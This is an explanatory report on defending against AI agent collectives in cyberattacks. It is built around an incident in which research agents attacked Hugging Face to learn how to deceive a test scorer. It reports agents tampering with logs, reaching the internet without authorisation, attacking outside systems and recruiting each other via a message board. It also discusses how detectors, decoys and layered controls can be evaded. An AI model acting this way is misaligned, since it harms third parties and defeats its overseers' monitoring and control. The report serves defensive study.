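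Clearer rules might have helped more than extra monitoring tools. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) advises companies to decide in advance which behaviours count as an incident, such as scanning a network or using credentials without authorisation, and how staff must respond. It also recommends comparing logs across agent runs, since some activity looks suspicious only when staff view the runs together. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

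OpenAI has also expanded a system that monitors agents' written reasoning. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents also tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors see.

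The claim is still a judgement made in hindsight, and OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the system produces. If the system paged staff whenever an agent bent a rule during a hacking test, they might start to ignore its alerts. An alert also does not guarantee action. On 27 June, the responders knew about the message board, but the test continued.

### Signs that an intruder is an agent

Hugging Face's staff could tell from the intruder's behaviour that it was probably not a person. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists several signs, and Elastic and iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describe the evidence for them.

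| Sign | Evidence from the July attack | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel activity | Thousands of actions from many short-lived environments | Any automated attack tool |
| Repeated actions | Commands sent again after they had succeeded | A script that retries automatically |
| Uneven skill | Expert steps followed by malformed or pointless commands | A beginner using an expert's tools |
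| Invented or irrelevant material | Thousands of lines of incoherent text; scattered benchmark code | A deliberate attempt to confuse investigators |
| Strange objectives | Searches that contained benchmark terms | A person interested in the benchmark |
| Carelessness | Encryption keys left behind | A careless person |

Repeated actions are an especially well-supported sign of an attack run by agents, because OpenAI's records help explain them. The post-mortem suggested that parallel copies of the agents had lost track of each other's actions. OpenAI found that agents in separate test runs had indeed reproduced the same technique for getting files out of a Hugging Face server.

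Invented material also appeared in the GTG-1002 campaign, where Claude made up some of its findings. At Hugging Face, such material made the clean-up more expensive because staff could not tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). SANS reports that staff rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

The benchmark terms are less likely to help detect other attacks. They appeared because the agents were taking a test, and a criminal's agents would have no reason to search for them.

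Google has found that AI attack tools trade stealth for speed, so noisy behaviour is not peculiar to OpenAI's agents. But attackers could be stealthier by running fewer agents more slowly, and better models will probably send fewer malformed commands. Elastic advises defenders to treat these signs as context for other evidence rather than as alarms on their own. That is good advice, especially as most of the evidence for the signs comes from a single attack. To know how reliable the signs are, researchers would also have to count how often they appear in attacks run by people.

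### Decoys for agents

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server or password, that no legitimate user should need to touch. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used a honeypot to look for AI agents among internet attackers. They planted text that a language model might obey but an ordinary script would ignore. They also timed the responses, because a model usually replies faster than a person.

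In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and found eight potential agents. That is roughly one potential agent per million attempts, although a single agent can make many attempts. In 2024, agents were evidently rare among attackers of this kind of server. The result is weak evidence about late 2026, and the method can miss agents that recognise planted text.

SANS recommends using fake identities, credentials and software registries as decoys because agents can't easily distinguish them from real ones. The July attack provides a different argument for decoys, because OpenAI's agents readily tried exposed credentials, including 14 that one agent tested and shared on the morning of 10 July. If one of those credentials had been a decoy, Hugging Face could have received a warning about 19 hours before its server disclosed internal files.

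OpenAI is adding decoys to its own research systems. The decoys will cause some false alarms, because an employee's coding agent might find a fake password and try it during legitimate work. An agent collective also has an advantage over a lone intruder, because an agent that recognises a decoy can warn the others.

### How delegation hides an attack from the supplier

A model supplier can read what an attacker asks for before any damage occurs. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, expresses this advantage mathematically. The attacker's goal *G* shapes the prompts *P*, the prompts shape the agent's actions *A*, and the actions leave traces in the logs *L*. Each step can lose information about the goal but cannot add any, so

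I(*G*; *P*) ≥ I(*G*; *A*) ≥ I(*G*; *L*).

Here, I(*G*; *P*) is the mutual information between the goal and the prompts, a measure of how much can be learned about the goal from the prompts. A supplier that reads all the prompts can therefore, in principle, learn at least as much about the goal as a victim that reads the logs.

Delegation makes attacks harder to detect in practice because it spreads the evidence over many sessions. Suppose the thief's orchestrator asks one subagent to list the clothes shop's servers, another to test a password and a third to sort a table of names. Each request could have come from the shop's own technical staff, so a safety filter that checks one session at a time may not flag any of them, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

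Azarafrooz built a benchmark to test whether detectors can recognise attacks run by agents. It covers 26 types of attack and gives the agents seven roles, such as customer support and code review. Each role has written rules that define what counts as a violation. The benchmark also includes harmless activity, some of which looks suspicious, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything.

In one set of 54 scenarios, the fragments of an attack are scattered among ordinary messages. In a second set of 54, a program softened the wording of the messages but preserved the evidence that connected them. This second set includes 12 attacks that cannot be detected by looking at each session separately.

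Azarafrooz compared three detectors based on Claude models:

| What the detector reads | What happened on the set with softened wording |
|---|---|
| One session at a time | It lost about half of its detection rate |
| Every message from all sessions at once | It lost about half of its detection rate |
| A selection of up to 50 suspicious fragments from all sessions | Its detection rate held up |

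The second result is surprising, because that detector had all the evidence and the text fit easily into its context window. The model apparently had trouble connecting a few important fragments in a long record. Combining all the messages also creates a risk, since pieces that are harmless in separate sessions can together form a prompt injection against the detector.

The benchmark's overall score is 0.7 × *F*₁ + 0.3 × *S*. *F*₁ combines the share of attacks that a detector catches before the harmful final step with the share of its alarms that are correct. *S* measures how stable the detector's selection of fragments is, because frequent reshuffling makes the detector more expensive to run. A detector with a perfectly stable selection would score 0.3 even if it caught no attacks, so the detection rates are more informative than the overall score.

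The experiment is small, so one scenario changes the detection rate on the 12 hardest attacks by about eight percentage points. Azarafrooz also designed the detector that performed best. Azarafrooz describes the results as a first indication of which designs can work and warns against using them to predict detection rates in real traffic.

Real suppliers also have to work out which sessions belong together. An attacker can use stolen access keys or spread the work over several accounts or suppliers. If someone used Claude for reconnaissance and a local model for the break-in, Anthropic would see only the less suspicious part.

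The mathematical argument also assumes that someone had a goal before writing the prompts. In July, nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. A detector that read every prompt would have found instructions for a hacking test and no mention of Hugging Face as a target. The agents developed the plan to attack later, in their reasoning and their messages to each other, which only OpenAI could have read before the break-in.

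## Defending against attackers made of many agents

Hugging Face could not read the agents' plan before the break-in, so it had to defend itself without knowing who would attack or why. A company that runs agents has more options because it can change their tasks, permissions and communication channels before an attack begins. Some measures make any break-in harder, while others specifically target delegation, initiation or recruitment.

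### Basic security and how far it goes

Four long-established measures help against any intruder:

- **Least privilege** gives each account and program only the permissions it needs, so a stolen account is less useful.
- **Separated networks** keep an intruder who controls one machine from reaching all the others.
- **Short-lived credentials** have often expired by the time an attacker finds them.
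- **Fast patching** closes known flaws before attackers can use them.

These measures still matter when the intruder is an agent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases through basic means such as exposed credentials. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, notes that AISI, in its incident report, credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage when its agents attacked outsiders.

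Keeping up with patches is getting harder. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record.

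OpenAI and the NCSC seem to disagree about whether best practice is enough. In August, OpenAI said that agent collectives would require "urgent upgrades of control environments". On 24 November, the NCSC wrote that best practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that none of them exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

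Both could be right, because they were describing different attackers. The NCSC had mostly seen people using public attack frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. OpenAI described an unreleased model whose agents found previously unknown flaws. The NCSC also claimed only that good practice could prevent the attacks, and many organisations don't follow it. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from the same month, calls for urgent investment in resilience.

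Small gaps also matter more when agents can check everything. Suppose a company has patched 990 of its 1,000 servers. A hacker with time to try 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding an unpatched one, but agents that try all 1,000 will find all ten.

A test published on 1 December brings the two views closer together. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attacking 100 such networks would cost about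 $17,000.

The network was in some respects easier to attack than a well-run company's network. No security staff responded to the intrusion, AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards.

The NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it now wants organisations to take systems off the internet wherever possible and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. The basics would then still be the right measures, but organisations would have to apply them faster and with fewer exceptions. OpenAI similarly calls least privilege, network separation and strong authentication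 "as vital as ever".

There is more disagreement about using AI for defence. OpenAI wants companies to have their own agents continuously attack their systems to find gaps. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on, according to Martin. A company could reasonably follow both by letting agents look for gaps but requiring a person's approval before they shut systems down.

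### Many attempts against a few controls

A large team of agents can defeat controls that rarely fail, simply by making many attempts. If a control fails with probability *q* each time, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

Suppose a control stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts. One person who tries ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through. If 700 agents try once each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 50 per cent.

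The usual remedy is to add a second control. The table shows how much this helps against 10,000 attempts when each control fails one time in 1,000.

| Controls | Chance that the agents get through |
|---|---|
| One control | 99.995% |
| Two controls that fail independently | 1% |
| Two controls, where the second also fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first does | 63% |
| Two independent controls, but the agents keep their progress after passing the first | 99.95% |

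In the second row, a single attempt has to defeat both controls, and one in a million does (0.001 × 0.001). In the third row, the controls share a weakness, such as accepting the same stolen credential, so one attempt in 10,000 succeeds (0.001 × 0.1). That is frequent enough for a large team.

In the last row, one agent gets past the first control and tells the others how, so they can all start at the second. They need an average of 1,000 attempts per control, or 2,000 in total, rather than a million. OpenAI argues that a collective must get past all of a company's independent controls "simultaneously". This is true only if defenders undo each gain before the agents can build on it, for instance by replacing credentials or rebuilding compromised machines.

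The calculation overstates the attacker's chances by treating attempts as independent, which they seldom are. If one attack fails, 10,000 copies of it would fail too. But the agents in July tried many different approaches and posted the ones that worked, so extra agents did improve their chances.

OpenAI's controls before the attack also depended on each other, because many agents shared one internal software service and one credential for it. Early in July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs and blocked the flaw the agents had used, but the agents soon found another flaw in the same service.

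OpenAI has since removed the service from the environment where it runs such agents. It now isolates risky code in virtual machines (simulated computers) and restricts network access around each virtual machine and around the whole cluster. If agents defeat the first restriction, the second should still hold, provided that the two do not rely on the same service or credential. OpenAI explains the purpose of these changes but gives no measurements of their effect.

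Legitimate teams need to share files and findings, so cutting channels between agents disrupts their work. A company can reduce this disruption by giving each team its own storage and each agent its own credential. Agents on unrelated tasks then have no common place to leave messages, and investigators can tell which agent did what.

### Preventing agents from starting an attack

A company that runs agents can make an attack that nobody ordered less likely by giving the agents tasks they can complete. The July message board was mostly about unsolved tasks, so removing those tasks would probably have reduced the agents' interest in cheating.

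It is hard to remove every impossible task, though, because a task that no model has solved might only be very difficult, and developers need difficult tasks to measure new models. OpenAI also says that faults in the computer systems make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable at the scale of its training runs. Giving agents credit for reporting that they are stuck may be more practical. OpenAI plans to train models to be more honest about their limits and failures, which could have a similar effect. But AISI's agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed, so developers would still need to contain agents even with better tasks.

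#### Containment and the power to halt

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and that the run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop matters because an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in May, yet agents got online again in July.

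OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system fails. The July agents averaged one action every 22 seconds, so they would have taken only one or two more actions before being stopped.

A central list of running models would also have helped with the clean-up in July, because a halt button is of limited use if nobody knows where all the copies are running. OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version.

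Someone still has to decide to end a test, but OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically when on-call staff do not respond to an alert. It has also proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this documentation with the safety arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but treats meeting their standard as a distant goal.

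#### Instructions, software and action review

OpenAI's preliminary finding that customers' instructions and software cut attacks on outside systems more than 100-fold comes from a new test based on ExploitGym. For comparison, OpenAI ran the models with the simpler, generic prompts that it uses to test research models. The test has several limits:

- OpenAI does not give the number of runs or the rates themselves.
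- It credits the result to ChatGPT's software in one passage and to its coding product, Codex, in another.
- The prompt and software changed together, so the result does not show which of them mattered.
- The test covers one benchmark, and OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall this far.

Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of attackers may not be enough for a very large group. Suppose 5 per cent of 40,000 agents, or 2,000, would attack outside systems under the original conditions. A hundredfold reduction would still leave 20. If those 20 could post their discoveries on a shared board, they might persuade others to join.

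OpenAI also tested "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose runs it already knew were dangerous, and it does not report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have blocked. A reviewer that checks only actions needing special permission might also miss agents that use credentials they already have to exchange messages.

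#### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also make a model worse at hacking before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

Moonshot's removal of training material lowered the model's measured hacking ability by about a tenth, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. General skill in programming and reasoning probably accounts for much of the remaining score. Because the model's weights are public, a group with time and money could probably undo the removal by training the model on the missing material. The removal may still deter casual misuse.

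### Deciding which agents to trust

An agent can recruit another only if the other agent accepts the request and is able to carry it out. Permissions limit what the recruited agent can do, and authentication shows who sent the request.

In *AI Security Priorities*, the contributing experts ranked permission rules for agents third in importance among the areas they considered. Gekker and colleagues want these rules to control individual actions and leave a record that auditors can check. They disclose that one of them co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. But the security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warn against giving agents overly broad access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

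There is some direct evidence that restricting agents' permissions works. OpenClaw's sandbox completely stopped the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the agent that reviewed code for ambient-code could not have altered any files even if hackerbot-claw had deceived it. Neither protection depended on the model recognising an attack.

Authentication is less useful against persuasion. Some of the July agents signed their messages, which proved who had sent a request but not whether the sender was entitled to make it. A receiving agent would also need a rule about whose requests it may accept. In the coat forecast, for example, the rule could be to accept tasks only from the manager or an orchestrator the manager had chosen. The agents would then reject a request to help break into the clothes shop, even if it came from a genuine fellow agent.

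Such a rule works better if software enforces it, because an agent that merely knows the rule can still be persuaded to break it. OpenAI is also training its models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels. It has to do this without making them bad at working together, which is another goal of their training.

### Traps for hostile agents

Defenders can use prompt injection too. In 2024, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built Mantis, which lures an attacking agent to decoy services and hides instructions in their replies. The instructions can keep the agent busy with pointless work, or get it to run commands that give the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis was more than 95 per cent effective in their experiments. A year later, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky tested a wider range of such tricks, some meant to hide valuable data from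 an agent and others to expose or stall the agent.

Results against 2024 models are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Claude, for example, refused the instructions that hackerbot-claw planted. But the OpenClaw experiments show that planted text still often works against other recent models, including some that an attacker could run privately.

Traps can be useful even when agents avoid them. Chocron and colleagues found that filtering suspicious text out of a hacking agent's input makes the agent less successful. An attacker may therefore have to choose between falling for some traps and losing useful information.

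Taking over the attacker's machine is a much riskier use of this method. It may be illegal even for a victim, and the machine may belong to someone else. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked from a Modal customer's application. If Hugging Face had retaliated automatically, it would have broken into another victim's systems.

### Deterrence and takedown without an operator

Deterrence works by threatening someone who could decide not to attack. States and criminals that use agents can still make that decision. *AI Security Priorities* gives top priority to a national strategy for deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, and Gekker and colleagues can assume that those governments have something to lose.

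Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so a threat of prosecution could only have made the company more careful. The agents did respond to the prospect of a penalty. They expected a scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating, so many of them broke into another company to learn how to deceive the scorer.

Takedown means disabling what an attack runs on, usually by seizing servers or closing accounts. This is already difficult when a person runs the attack. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers automatically register new accounts with model suppliers to replace ones they lose. It also described PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that uses Google's Gemini model to operate the device. Its operators could switch it to a new command server or Gemini access key without reinstalling it, so blocking one server would not have ended the operation. Google disabled the accounts and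 other assets connected with the malware.

When there is no operator, only the agents can replace what defenders take down. The developer can also stop its own agents, as OpenAI did. But what agents leave behind can outlast them and help later agents, as it did in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. A takedown therefore has to include stolen credentials, hidden accounts and message boards as well as the agents.

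The HACCA report plans for a harder case, in which agents run on computers that no cooperative developer controls. It proposes four lines of defence:

- **Delay:** protect the files of powerful models from theft, and give trusted defenders access to new abilities before others get them.
- **Defend:** find and fix flaws automatically, with government help for organisations such as hospitals and utilities that cannot afford good security.
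- **Detect:** share information about autonomous attacks and set up decoys for agents.
- **Disrupt:** make it harder for agents to obtain computers and money, partly through stricter identity checks on customers.

The report also recommends that governments that build such systems themselves fund reliable kill switches and tools that monitor whether an agent is still pursuing its assigned goal. It calls for senior officials to approve high-risk operations after a written risk assessment, and for states to affirm that existing norms against attacking civilians, critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems also apply to HACCAs.

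Identity checks would be most useful against an agent that has to rent its own computers. They would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which used their developer's computers, or the criminals who stole access to AI services from their victims. Kill switches have a similar limitation, because a criminal has little reason to install one. If a government installed one, an adversary who discovered how to trigger it could disable the government's system.

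The report describes its countermeasures as starting points that nobody has yet validated. Helping hospitals and utilities protect themselves is probably the safest investment among them, since a well-protected hospital is harder to break into whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a group of agents that no one sent.
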